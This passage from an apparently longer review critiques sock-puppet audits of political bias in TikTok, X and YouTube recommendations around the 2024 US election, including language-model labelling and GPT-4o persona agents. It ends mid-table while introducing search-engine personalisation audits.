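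*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a large scale. TikTok suits the method because an algorithm picks almost all the videos in its main feed, the For You page. On YouTube, viewers usually choose the next video, which makes it harder to separate the effect of their choices from that of the algorithm. The same team had found a left-leaning skew in YouTube's recommendations in 2023.

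### From new account to recorded feed

Each week from April 30 to early November 2024, the team opened 21 TikTok accounts, each on its own phone. The accounts had invented names and ages from 22 to 24. The team assigned three accounts to each of seven conditions: Democratic or Republican in New York (a safe Democratic state), Texas (a safe Republican state) or Georgia (a swing state), and neutral in Georgia only. New accounts are practically interchangeable, so later differences between the groups should come from the assigned party or state.

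To choose channels for seeding, the researchers searched TikTok for words such as "Trump" and "Biden" and compiled 54 channels that posted mainly about politics and consistently favoured one party. They matched each Democratic channel with a Republican one that had a similar number of followers and likes, and used the ten closest pairs. Two Republican channels disappeared during the study, so the team added two more pairs. During the one-day seeding, each Democratic or Republican account watched up to 50 recent videos from each of eight randomly chosen channels on its side, for a minute per video. Republican accounts watched fewer videos on average because some of their channels had posted fewer than 50, and the researchers adjusted for this difference. They did not seed the neutral accounts.

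For the next six days, each account watched up to 1,200 videos on its For You page, for up to ten seconds each. It treated attacks on its own party like any other video, which a real supporter might not do.

Many runs failed because TikTok suspended the account as a bot or the account lost its internet connection, and the team kept 323 of 567 runs. It matched each Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week, and cut the end of the longer run so that both had the same number of recommendations. Otherwise the longer run would have looked less political, because political videos were most common just after seeding and then became rarer. The researchers dropped pairs in which either account had watched fewer than 150 videos. The remaining runs contained 284,093 recommendations of 176,252 different videos.

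### Labelling by language model

There were too many videos for anyone to watch, and hashtags are a poor guide to a video's politics. In an earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) found that Democratic-leaning channels' six most-used hashtags included "#trump" and "#donaldtrump".

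The team gave the videos' English transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. The three models classified each video by whether it was political, whether it concerned the election or its main figures, and whether it was pro-Democratic, anti-Democratic, pro-Republican, anti-Republican or neutral. The team used the majority answer as the label. The models could give three different answers on stance, but at least two matched for 89.4% of the videos. Three political science students also labelled 500 transcripts by hand to check the models' accuracy.

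Only 22.8% of the unique videos had transcripts. To check whether the rest were similar, the students watched 2,000 untranscribed videos from each party's accounts. Fewer of these were political, but the split between the parties among those that were did not differ significantly from the split in the transcribed videos. The missing transcripts are therefore unlikely to have created the partisan gap, although the models could still misclassify a transcribed video whose message depended on its pictures or tone.

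The categories are a bigger problem. The researchers counted anti-Democratic videos as Republican-aligned, but people on the left also attack Democrats. In 2024 many of them criticised Joe Biden over the war in Gaza or urged him to leave the race. Because the scheme has no separate category for criticism from the left, such a video could be labelled anti-Democratic and count as cross-partisan when a Democratic account received it. Anti-Democratic videos account for most of the cross-partisan gap.

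### What TikTok recommended

The researchers gave each account a score:

score = share of its political videos that were Republican-aligned − share that were Democratic-aligned

A score of +1 means every political video was Republican-aligned, and −1 means every one was Democratic-aligned. Accounts on both sides mostly received content that matched their seeding, and more so as the election approached. But Republican-seeded accounts received about 11.5% more co-partisan content than Democratic-seeded ones, while Democratic-seeded accounts received about 7.5% more cross-partisan content. The gap in co-partisan content appeared in all three states.

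The article does not say whether these are relative differences or percentage points, but its other figures only fit percentage points. It breaks down the cross-partisan videos like this:

| Cross-partisan videos | Democratic-seeded accounts | Republican-seeded accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the other party | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Attacking the account's own party | 14.2% | 5.8% |
| Total | 17.1% | 8.1% |

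Democratic accounts received more than twice the share of cross-partisan videos, so a relative difference would be over 100%. The gap in the table is nine points rather than 7.5, presumably because the researchers averaged the figures differently. The two headline gaps also add up to 19 points, which matches the overall skew of about 0.2 that the article reports on its scoring scale. (The article's results section gives the first gap as 11.8, and the preprint also uses both figures.)

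Almost all of the cross-partisan gap came from attack videos. Cross-partisan videos clustered around immigration, crime and foreign policy for Democratic accounts, and around abortion for Republican ones.

In the TikTok audit, Democratic accounts received more Democratic-aligned than Republican-aligned videos, though their feeds were less one-sided than the Republican accounts' feeds. Dolan (2026), in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, therefore overstated the result by writing that the app tended to show more conservative than liberal material whatever the user's initial interests.

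### Could popularity explain the gap?

To test whether the popularity of Republican-aligned videos could explain the imbalance, the researchers simulated feeds that depended only on public engagement figures. For each week, they drew random samples from the videos their accounts had seen up to then, giving videos with more likes, for example, a higher chance of selection. They calculated the partisan balance of each sample, repeated the process 100 times and compared the average with the real feeds.

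They did the same with views, shares, comments, channel followers and several combinations of these. Some versions also favoured recent videos. The paper gives the number of models as 48 in the main text but 39 in the methods section (13 measures, each with three ways of treating a video's age). None of the models produced a Republican skew as large as the one observed on TikTok, and many produced a Democratic skew.

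This is good evidence that TikTok was not just following public popularity counts. It is much weaker evidence against engagement in general as the explanation, because TikTok does not publish how long people watch each video. Suppose young Democrats tend to watch attacks on their party to the end because the videos make them angry. A system that predicts watch time would then show them more attacks, even if it applied the same rules to Republicans. The audit's models would miss this because they use a video's total popularity, while TikTok can predict how a particular kind of user will respond.

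The researchers looked for signs of such behaviour in a sample of 500 comments. Republican-aligned comments made up 12.9% of those on Democratic-aligned videos, and Democratic-aligned comments made up 8.5% of those on Republican-aligned videos. The difference was not statistically significant and was in the wrong direction to explain the skew. But people comment on very few of the videos they watch, so the sample is weak evidence about watch time.

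The team also estimated that, to explain the whole skew, a hidden factor would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as much as the combined public measures did. Watch time could still be such a factor, because there is no particular reason for a gap in watch time to be similar in size to a gap in likes or shares.

Another weakness is that the models used only videos that TikTok had already shown to the test accounts, so they can't reveal what TikTok left out or whether the available videos were balanced.

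The researchers also ran a regression that adjusted for engagement, state and week. As printed, its equation has both a term for Democratic accounts and a separate constant for every account. Those constants would absorb any fixed difference between Democratic and Republican accounts, so the model could not estimate that difference. The notation may be imprecise, but this makes the adjusted result harder to assess.

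In interviews with Dolan, the researchers were sometimes less cautious than in their article. Talal Rahwan said that the gaps had "survived 48 robustness checks", although all 48 models test versions of one explanation on the same videos. Yasir Zaki said that differences in how people engage with the content could not explain the result, but the article claims this only for engagement that outsiders can observe. Zaki did make clear that the study documents outcomes, not intent. Dolan did not quote TikTok or any outside researcher.

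### Unequal seeds and an unequal supply

The Democratic and Republican seed channels had similar numbers of followers, but eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* says that the team had not fully anticipated this difference and that its experiment reflected an imbalance in the real supply of partisan content.

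The difference in creators may be the most serious weakness in the comparison. If TikTok groups users partly by the kind of creator they watch, someone who watches members of Congress may appear interested in government, while someone who watches independent commentators may appear interested in partisan argument. The second person could then be shown more co-partisan content even if TikTok applied the same rules to both. The Republican seed videos also contained more attacks on the other party than support for their own, whereas the Democratic ones were fairly balanced. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the share of attacks in an account's seed videos did not predict whether it was later shown attacks. This finding reduces the concern about tone, but it does not address the difference in creators.

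The wider supply of videos may also have been uneven. In the preprint, the team identified 75 Republican-aligned and 56 Democratic-aligned channels. Among the top 50 on each side, the typical Republican channel had more followers and likes, despite posting fewer videos. But they found these channels through videos TikTok recommended to their sock-puppet accounts, so the count doesn't measure supply independently of the algorithm.

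*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) was a smaller study with more closely matched seeds. It paired channels by type as well as number of followers, such as Kamala Harris with Donald Trump, CNN with Fox News, and MSNBC with Newsmax. A pilot had shown that passively watching partisan videos was not enough to give an account a clear leaning, so the accounts searched for each channel by name and watched ten of its videos, repeating this for at least three days. They did not follow or like anything, partly to avoid inflating public counts that real users see.

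To check that the seeding had worked, Yan and Wu labelled about 60 recommended videos per account by hand. For left-leaning accounts, 45% of the videos leaned left and 5% leaned right. For right-leaning accounts, 41% leaned right and 6% leaned left. Yan and Wu saw no sign of the Republican advantage that the larger study found. Their results don't refute that study, because they had only 17 usable accounts, worked five months after the election and excluded accounts that had not picked up a clear leaning. But the results suggest that the choice of seeds could matter, which the election audit could have tested by using several different sets.

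### Lost runs and new accounts

Pair matching reduces the risk that failed runs favoured one party, but it can't recover the missing periods. Texas had usable data for only 18 weeks, compared with 26 in New York and 27 in Georgia. Its accounts went offline in late July and early August, just after Biden left the race. The team planned to require 500 videos per account but lowered the threshold to 150 when runs were shorter than expected. It registered its plan before analysing the data but only shortly before collection ended, so the registration did not fix the choice of seed channels in advance.

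Each account lasted a week, so the results describe the first days of a young adult's account and may not apply to someone who has used TikTok for years. TikTok stepped up its bot detection after November 11, which ended data collection and prevented the team from checking whether the skew outlasted the election.

The researchers also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were seeing more content from their own side. But the questions covered the period from March 2024 to roughly March 2025, which included Trump's victory and return to office, so the answers at best weakly support what the accounts recorded during the campaign.

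### How much politics was in the feed?

Ibrahim and colleagues used a score that excludes non-political videos, so an account with one political video in 100 can have the same score as an account with 50. If a tenth of a feed is political, a gap of 11.5 percentage points among the political videos amounts to about one video in 100 across the whole feed.

Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, directly studied how much of this content the platform shows. They ran about 200 sock-puppet accounts during the 2024 election and collected more than 217,000 different videos. Even the accounts that engaged only with news and politics received, on average, fewer than 0.3 news videos and about 1.6 other political videos per browsing session. Most of the election content came from ordinary users, and far less came from news organisations.

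A feed can contain few political videos and still favour one side, so these results are compatible with the partisan skew, but they limit how much it could have affected a typical feed. The amount of political content also depends on what an account has followed or watched. *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025) describes about 200 accounts that followed different mixes of lifestyle influencers and news channels, such as ten of one and two of the other. Accounts that followed more news channels saw more campaign posts, though some campaign posts reached every group, apparently because they were popular. An account that has just watched hundreds of partisan videos, as in the Nature study, is likely to be shown more political content than most people are.

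### The order of comments

Two users can also watch the same video and see different comments first. Yan and Wu's study focused on this difference. Nine left-leaning accounts, eight right-leaning accounts and five unseeded accounts opened the same 65 election videos in April 2025. The videos came from politically central channels. In a sample of each video's comments, GPT-4o had classified at least a quarter as left-leaning and at least a quarter as right-leaning. The model's classifications matched the researchers' own labels for 84% of a set of 100 comments.

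To compare the top ten comments that two accounts saw, the researchers first calculated how far the sets differed:

distance = 1 − (number of comments both accounts saw ÷ number of different comments seen by either)

If two accounts share nine of their ten comments, they have seen 11 different comments between them, and the distance is 1 − 9/11, or 0.18. The average was below 0.08 for every video, so most pairs of accounts saw the same ten comments.

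The order varied more. Two accounts with the same leaning can also see comments in different orders, so the researchers had to check whether accounts with opposite leanings differed more than that. For each video, they ranked all pairs of accounts by how different their comment orders were and calculated:

R = (average rank of pairs from different groups − average rank of pairs from the same group) ÷ (N(N − 1)/4)

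Here N is the number of accounts in the comparison. R is 1 if every pair from different groups differs more than every pair from the same group, and about 0 if group membership makes no difference. For most videos R was close to 0, but for more than a quarter it was above 0.25. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts differed most on videos where one side dominated the comments.

It is less clear whether TikTok moved comments that matched an account's political leaning to the top. Only five of the videos with strong reordering had enough comments from both sides to check, and all five came from the public affairs broadcaster C-SPAN. On some of them, right-leaning accounts saw right-leaning comments higher up. The pattern for left-leaning comments was inconsistent, and on one video a left-leaning comment was more likely to appear in fourth place for right-leaning accounts than for left-leaning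 ones.

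## How closely sock puppets resemble real users: X and YouTube

The accounts in the TikTok election audit watched every video the same way, regardless of topic. Real users skip, linger, like, argue and follow hundreds of others, and platforms use much of this behavior to choose what to show next. A sock puppet's feed is good evidence about a real user's feed only if the differences between puppet and user have little effect on what the auditor is measuring. Researchers studying X and YouTube have examined this by simulating a platform, by letting AI models choose what to like, and by copying real people's viewing histories.

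### Testing audits on a simulated platform

Outsiders cannot rerun a real user's feed on X with one setting changed, so *Auditing the audits*, by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, simulates feeds instead. Volunteers installed a browser add-on that recorded 16.7 million tweets as Twitter displayed them, along with the volunteers' 91,129 likes and 20,724 retweets. The researchers trained models on these records to predict whether a user would like or retweet a tweet. They then simulated 15 days of feeds for 6,363 real accounts that had taken part in French political discussion.

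For each session, the program gathered tweets that the user's friends (the accounts the user follows) had posted or retweeted in the previous 18 hours. It produced one feed sorted by the probability of a like plus the probability of a retweet, and another sorted by time. The researchers could then change an audit setting and see how the measured difference between the two feeds changed. One of their measures was the median age of the tweets:

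| Setting | Chronological feed | Engagement-ranked feed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with 10 to 100 friends | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Accounts with a realistic number of friends | 47 minutes | 4.5 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Sessions of 10 tweets | 25 minutes | 4.5 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Sessions of 50 tweets | 67 minutes | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours |

An audit whose accounts follow few others therefore understates the difference. When someone follows a thousand accounts, their chronological feed can consist entirely of tweets from the last few minutes, while the ranking model draws on far more material. One sentence in the paper's results says that following few accounts would make an audit overestimate the difference, but the paper's figures and discussion support the opposite conclusion. Three-quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 accounts, while the accounts in one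 earlier audit followed fewer than 60.

Short sessions, by contrast, overstate the effect of ranking, because ranking matters most at the top of the feed. A measure of author variety was 40% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one over the first ten tweets, but about 30% lower with realistic session lengths. The volunteers' median session was 30 tweets.

The simulation also showed how an average over all users can mislead. Overall, ranking by engagement showed tweets by far-right members of parliament 70% more often than the chronological feed did. But when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti divided users by their politics, each group mostly saw more from its own side. Far-left users, for example, saw 42% more tweets from communist members and 31% fewer from the centrist governing party. The overall average depends partly on how many users of each leaning are in the sample and how strongly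 the ranking favours each group's own side. The large study by Twitter's researchers, which found that the algorithm favoured the mainstream right in most countries, reported only such averages.

One exception was that far-left users also saw up to twice as many tweets from some far-right members. These politicians shared the users' hostility to elites, which a left-right scale does not capture. The results also depended on the choice of measure. Far-left users saw 34% more tweets from members of the left-wing party LFI in the ranked feed, but the number of far-left users who saw at least one such tweet fell by 10%.

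The exact figures do not apply to X because the simulated feeds contained no posts from strangers, gave likes and retweets equal weight, and did not adapt to what users did. But friends and session length matter for reasons general enough that an auditor of the real platform should expect similar effects.

### Accounts that follow but never react

Ye, Luceri and Ferrara studied posts from accounts the user does not follow, which the simulation left out. These posts made up more than half of their partisan accounts' feeds on X. A chronological feed has no equivalent, so *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* uses balanced accounts as its baseline.

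The team ran 120 accounts in four groups of 30. Each left-leaning account followed ten left or centre-left news outlets, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz, and the accounts of the House and Senate Democrats. Right-leaning accounts followed the Republican equivalents. Balanced accounts followed a mix of centre-left and centre-right outlets and both presidential candidates, and neutral accounts followed nobody. A program collected 500 to 700 posts from each account's For You feed four times a day from October 2 to November 19, 2024. The accounts never liked, replied to or reposted anything.

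Compared with balanced accounts, partisan accounts saw more of their own side and less of the other. Some leading commentators appeared over 50% more often. Among the authors X amplified, the average increase was 37% for left-leaning accounts and 30% for right-leaning ones.

This baseline would not reveal a boost that X gave right-leaning authors equally for all users, because those authors would also appear more often in the balanced accounts' feeds. The neutral accounts are a better check. Among the 20 authors X showed them most, right-leaning authors received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning authors 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%. Ye and colleagues call this a default right-leaning bias, but they did not measure the supply of posts, so it could also reflect who was posting most or attracting most attention around the election. The figures also describe the feed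 of a new user who follows nobody.

The partisan accounts were not very lifelike either, with 14 friends and sessions of more than 500 posts. The researchers partly corrected for the long sessions by giving more weight to posts near the top, assuming that the first fifth of the feed gets 70% of users' attention. They took that figure from research on how views are spread across a creator's videos on TikTok and YouTube, not on how attention falls as a person scrolls.

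Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, gave their accounts more natural networks. Before the 2022 US midterms, they created 20 Twitter accounts and had each follow one Senate candidate, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Twice a day, each account followed six more users. Half the accounts chose from people retweeted by accounts they already followed, and half took Twitter's suggestions. The resulting networks included many non-political users. Of the 18 accounts that produced usable data, five ended up with left-leaning networks, five with right-leaning ones and eight with neutral ones.

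In November 2022 the accounts collected the first 50 tweets from both feeds twice a day. The researchers scored each tweet's author from −1 (left) to +1 (right) based on whom that author retweeted. The algorithmic feed shifted the average author score about 0.12 to the right. Having a right-leaning network instead of a left-leaning one shifted it by 1.54, more than ten times as much.

Left-leaning accounts saw less election content in the algorithmic feed (25% of tweets) than in the chronological one (31%). Since non-political authors score near zero, these accounts' feeds may have moved right mainly because they became less political. By contrast, accounts with neutral and right-leaning networks received feeds that leaned further right than the people they followed.

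How a sock puppet builds its network also matters. An earlier paper by four of the same researchers, *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024), found that following Twitter's suggestions produced less political and more ideologically mixed networks than following the people whom friends retweeted. An auditor who uses only one of these methods therefore influences the feed's leaning before measuring it.

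The same account settings can also have very different effects on different sites. Caki (2026), in *Comparing Algorithmic Curation Across Social Media Platforms Using Sock Puppet Agents*, ran identical left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral accounts on X, Bluesky and Truth Social, the network founded by Donald Trump, and collected 350,327 posts between December 2025 and May 2026. Political posts made up 21% of the feed on X, 36% on Bluesky and 79% on Truth Social for accounts that gave no sign of their interests. Truth Social's feed leaned right for every account. Bluesky's feed leaned left at the start and changed little in response to an account's politics. X's feed started right of centre and adapted the most, especially to left-leaning accounts.

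People choose platforms that suit their politics, so these differences don't measure bias in the three algorithms. Even a neutral algorithm on Truth Social would be ranking mostly right-leaning posts.

### AI agents as users

Sock puppets that never react to posts give a platform little of the information it gets from real users. Scripting their reactions, however, makes differences between feeds harder to explain. If an auditor programs a "young" account to like different posts from an "old" one, their feeds may differ because of the persona's age or because of the likes. Morosini and colleagues, a team led from MIT, designed their audit of X to separate these two effects.

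Each of the 14 personas described a user's age, gender, location, race, education and politics. The demographic details came from census data, and the politics came from a Pew Research Center classification that sorts Americans into nine groups, from "Faith and Flag Conservatives" to "Progressive Left". Each description became a fixed prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which made the account's decisions.

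Each persona had 80 accounts, or 1,120 in total, which the team divided at random into four groups of 20. In one group, the X profile matched the persona. In each of the others, the team changed one trait that X could observe or guess:

- **Age:** the date of birth given at registration.
- **Gender:** the display name.
- **Location:** the internet address.

The prompt stayed the same, so GPT-4o might go on choosing posts as a 25-year-old progressive while the profile gave an age of 55.

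GPT-4o first chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. From November 5 to 28, 2024, each account then had eight daily sessions of about ten minutes each, four in the For You feed and four in the chronological Following feed. For every post, the model decided whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts recorded more than 200,000 posts and published none of their own. The team consulted a law clinic about the legality of the method.

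The effect of a trait is the average outcome for accounts with the changed profile, minus the average for accounts with the original profile and the same persona:

τ(p, k) = E[Y | C = k, π_p] − E[Y | C = 0, π_p]

p is the persona, and π_p is the prompt that sets its behaviour. C is the version of the profile, with 0 for the original and k for one of the three changes. E is the average, and Y is the outcome, which in the main analysis was the share of a type of content in the For You feed minus its share in the Following feed. For example, if right-leaning posts are 3 percentage points more common in For You than in Following for the original accounts, and 5 points more common for accounts with an older profile, the effect of age for that persona is 2 points.

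The agents follow a fixed rule of behaviour, but once X shows two accounts different posts, the agents will like different posts, and X will react to those likes. The formula therefore measures the total effect of the trait, including the effects of this feedback.

### What the agents saw

The team first compared the two feeds, ignoring the changed traits. The table shows how much the For You feed amplified each type of content relative to the Following feed.

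| Content | All accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −6.1% (not significant) | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Political | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Toxic | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |

Right-leaning posts rose from about 15% of the feed to 18%, and the increase was nearly the same for both groups of personas. In the French simulation, by contrast, the right's apparent advantage largely disappeared once the researchers divided users by their politics.

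The result is also compatible with the audit that used balanced accounts. Left-leaning accounts in that audit saw less from the right, but its baseline would hide a boost that X gave to everyone.

These results don't show that X deliberately favours the right. The For You feed includes posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, and right-leaning posts may have been unusually common or popular in the weeks after Trump's victory. The Following feed, which served as the baseline, also had more right-leaning posts than left-leaning ones (14.9% against 6.5%), perhaps because of the mix of personas or the accounts X suggested to them.

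Changing age, gender or location had little effect on average. Only two of the 18 tests (three traits against six types of content) reached the usual threshold for significance. An older profile increased the For You feed's surplus of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location reduced its surplus of polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests. X may also have missed some of the signals, since it had to guess gender from a name and location from an internet address.

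The results for individual personas suggest that some averages near zero hide effects in opposite directions. Of 252 estimates (14 personas, three traits and six types of content), 26 were significant, when chance alone would produce about 13. For all six types of content, joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that the traits had no effect on any persona. But the team treats this analysis as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts. It supports the claim that X's response to a trait varies by user, but does not reliably show which users are affected or in which direction.

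### Does a language model react as a person would?

Morosini and colleagues argue that their agents don't need to imitate people perfectly. To measure the effect of a trait, the agents only have to follow the same rule in every group and behave realistically enough for X to personalise their feeds. If GPT-4o's habits add the same amount to the result in both groups, subtracting one group's result from the other's removes it. But the habits could also change how strongly X responds to a trait, and subtraction would not remove that effect.

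The amplification figures depend more on how realistic the personas are, because each like affects what the feed shows next. Toxic posts were 80% more common in the algorithmic feed for left-leaning personas. If GPT-4o plays a progressive as someone who often opens the replies to hostile posts, X may have shown more toxic posts in response to that behavior. Civelli and colleagues found that models playing political characters tended to defend their own side, so some exaggeration would not be surprising.

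The agents were more active than most people. Their prompt required them to engage with at least one in every five posts, while the volunteers in *Auditing the audits* liked or retweeted about one tweet in 150. The agents could meet their quota by reading replies, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. The time an agent spent on a post also depended on how long GPT-4o took to answer, which does not indicate interest in the post.

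| | Accounts followed | Posts per session | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users described by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | More than 150 for three-quarters of users | 30 (median) | About one like or retweet per 150 tweets |
| Partisan accounts of Ye and colleagues | 14 | 500 to 700 | None |
| Accounts of Duskin and colleagues | 12 more each day | 50 per feed | None, apart from following |
| Agents of Morosini and colleagues | Chosen by GPT-4o from X's suggestions | About ten minutes' worth | At least one per five posts |

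No audit in the table matches ordinary users in every column. Researchers could test the agents directly by showing the same posts to people who fit each persona and comparing their choices with GPT-4o's. Repeating the audit with a different model would also help. For now, the best reason to take the right-leaning result seriously is that audits using passive accounts in 2022 and 2024, which have different weaknesses, also found some tilt to the right. The randomised feed experiment on X, which used real users, is a further check.

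### Why YouTube audits disagree

YouTube has a longer history of such disputes. Critics have claimed that its recommendations lead people step by step towards extremism. Recommendations appear on the homepage and in a sidebar next to each video, and the top sidebar video, marked "up next", plays automatically unless the viewer intervenes. Some researchers tested the claim with accounts that had no viewing history, which cannot show how the system responds to a user's past viewing. Others studied real people's browsing records, which show what people watched but not what YouTube offered them.

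Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 sock puppets for *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each puppet watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, for 30 seconds per video. It then recorded its homepage and followed the "up next" recommendations for 20 videos.

The first video on the homepage was very left-wing for 58% of the very left-wing accounts and very right-wing for 66% of the very right-wing ones. There was little sign of a steady drift to the extremes. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average position of like-minded videos moved only from −0.75 to −0.79 on the far left and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the far right. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, but their share grew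 as the accounts kept watching, and about a third of accounts encountered at least one of these channels.

For *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) ran 360 accounts on 36 phones. Each account watched 30 videos from one political category, then 30 from the same or another category, and then followed the top recommendation 30 times. They found that YouTube drew accounts away from both extremes, but more strongly from the far right. On the homepages of new accounts with no watch history, 42% of news and political videos were left-wing and 6% were right-wing, with most of the rest in the centre.

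That last result is based on only about 160 recommendations across 272 accounts, since just 3% of the videos shown to new accounts were about news and politics. It also depends on the baseline. The researchers compared the recommendations with the number of videos in each category of a large collection. But left-wing videos in that collection also had the most views, so a homepage that favoured popular videos would lean left.

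The two studies seem to conflict over the political centre. In the audit by Haroon and colleagues, accounts trained on centrist videos got a right-wing or very right-wing video in first place 44% of the time, and one from the left only about a quarter of the time. The accounts in the two studies had different histories, and the teams labelled politics differently. Haroon and colleagues judged each video by the politics of the Twitter users who shared it, while Ibrahim and colleagues used earlier researchers' categories for channels. A skew that appears under only one labelling method is weak evidence about the algorithm.

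### Separating choice from recommendation

Neither audit shows what a person would have watched without following the recommendations. An account that always plays the next video may end up watching fairly partisan material, but if the person it imitates would have chosen something even more partisan, the recommendations had a moderating effect.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) designed their study, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, to compare bots with real users. They selected 125 sequences of 120 videos from the viewing histories of a panel of 87,988 US desktop users. Most sequences came from heavy viewers of far-right content, who are too rare to appear in useful numbers in an ordinary sample.

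Four accounts watched the first 60 videos of a sequence, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One account then continued with the real person's next 60 videos. The other three followed simple rules: always take the "up next" video, pick a random video from the sidebar, or pick one at random from the homepage. The researchers calculated:

preference = partisanship of the videos the person chose − partisanship of the videos the rule-following account watched

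A positive result means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied. The result was positive for all three rules and largest for the homepage rule. It was also larger for people with more far-right videos in the first half of their history, and small for those who watched mostly centrist material.

In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to a centrist viewer's videos. After about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like those of a centrist viewer. The homepage changed more slowly and still included a few far-right videos after 90.

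These findings are more compatible with those of Haroon and colleagues than they first appear, because recommendations can lean towards a user's side and still be more moderate than what the user would choose. In the larger audit, the homepage also matched the accounts' politics only partly.

Even with more accounts, the experiment could not show what far-right viewers would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything. The real viewers had been using YouTube, and some of the 60 videos they went on to "choose" were probably recommendations they had clicked. Years of earlier recommendations may also have shaped their tastes. The experiment does show that these viewers would have watched a more moderate mix of videos if they had let YouTube choose from that point on.

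Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their tests in 2023, four years after YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce borderline content and harmful misinformation, so their study cannot settle whether earlier claims of radicalisation were true when critics made them. They also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and gave every video from a channel the same political score.

### Browsing history and shared devices

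A clean sock puppet also lacks a browsing history outside the platform. Google, which owns YouTube, collects data through tools on many other websites. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) are testing whether this data affects recommendations. Their sock puppets watch one sports video to activate the homepage, visit news articles on other sites, and return to YouTube. Some use Chrome with its default settings, and others use Brave, a browser that blocks trackers.

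In early results from 100 accounts, using Chrome to visit articles containing misinformation made YouTube's recommendations more similar to known false claims, but using Brave did not. The increase was tiny, at 0.0134 on a measure of textual similarity with a maximum of 1. A video debunking a claim may also resemble it as closely as one repeating it. The team has not yet measured the political leaning of the recommendations. If browsing does affect recommendations, audits that start with an empty browser will miss part of what shapes a real person's feed.

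Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) observed real users before designing the sock puppets for *Empire Amplifier*. Parents in Kyrgyzstan feared that YouTube was leading their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. During months of visits to 15 families, researchers saw children watch 74 videos, 70 of them in Russian. The audit team then created accounts that watched ten videos for either children or adults, in either Kyrgyz or Russian, and browsed for eight more steps. Students in Bishkek labelled the languages by hand.

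Accounts that had watched Russian children's videos kept getting mostly Russian recommendations, and those that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults kept getting mostly Kyrgyz ones. Accounts that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos also got mostly Kyrgyz recommendations at first, but by the eighth step YouTube was recommending more English videos and more videos without words. Escher and colleagues argue that a shortage of material cannot explain this, because two Kyrgyz channels alone offer over 1,300 hours for children. That is plenty for one child, but the algorithm could still be favouring the most popular videos, and the researchers do not identify the mechanism.

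The visits had also shown that families often share a phone or television, while most sock-puppet audits assume one user per account. When an account watched Kyrgyz videos for adults before Kyrgyz children's videos, Kyrgyz remained more common than Russian or English in its recommendations through all eight steps. Even accounts that watched Russian children's videos got more Kyrgyz recommendations if they had first watched Kyrgyz videos for adults.

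## Repeated queries: search engines and AI answers

A search engine or chatbot responds to a question, so an auditor can send the same question from two accounts and compare the answers. This takes much less preparation than building up a realistic feed. But the answers can differ for reasons unrelated to the users, and a chatbot may give the same user two different answers to the same question within a minute.

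### Twin accounts and waiting times

Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, describe a procedure for search engines that they first published in 2013. They wanted to measure personalisation, meaning changes that a search engine makes to its results because of who is asking. That meant controlling for everything else that can change the results:

| Other cause of differences | How the researchers dealt with it |
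|---|---|
| The search engine updates its index of the web | All accounts sent each query at the same moment |
| Data centres hold slightly different indexes | All queries went to one fixed address at the search company |
| Results depend on location | All accounts used neighbouring internet addresses |
| One query affects the next | Each account waited 11 minutes between queries |
| The company tests changes on some users | One account had an identical twin |

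A twin account has the same settings as one of the test accounts and sends the same queries at the same time. Any difference between the two accounts' results is noise. If the results for a "male" and a "female" account differ no more than the twins' results do, the test provides no evidence that the search engine uses gender.

The waiting time between searches avoids what Hannák and colleagues call the carry-over effect. When they searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, the results included the chain's shops in Hawaii. After a search for "test", a search for "touring" returned pages about the Turing test, and only about seven of the ten results matched those of a fresh search. The effect disappeared after ten minutes. Bing and DuckDuckGo did not show it. In a political audit, carry-over could make results for "tax cuts" depend on which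 candidate the auditor had just looked up.

To compare two pages of results, the researchers used the Jaccard index, which is 1 minus the distance that Yan and Wu calculated for TikTok comments, so a higher figure means more overlap. In this invented example, two accounts search for "immigration policy" and each letter stands for a web page:

| Account | Results, from first to last |
|---|---|
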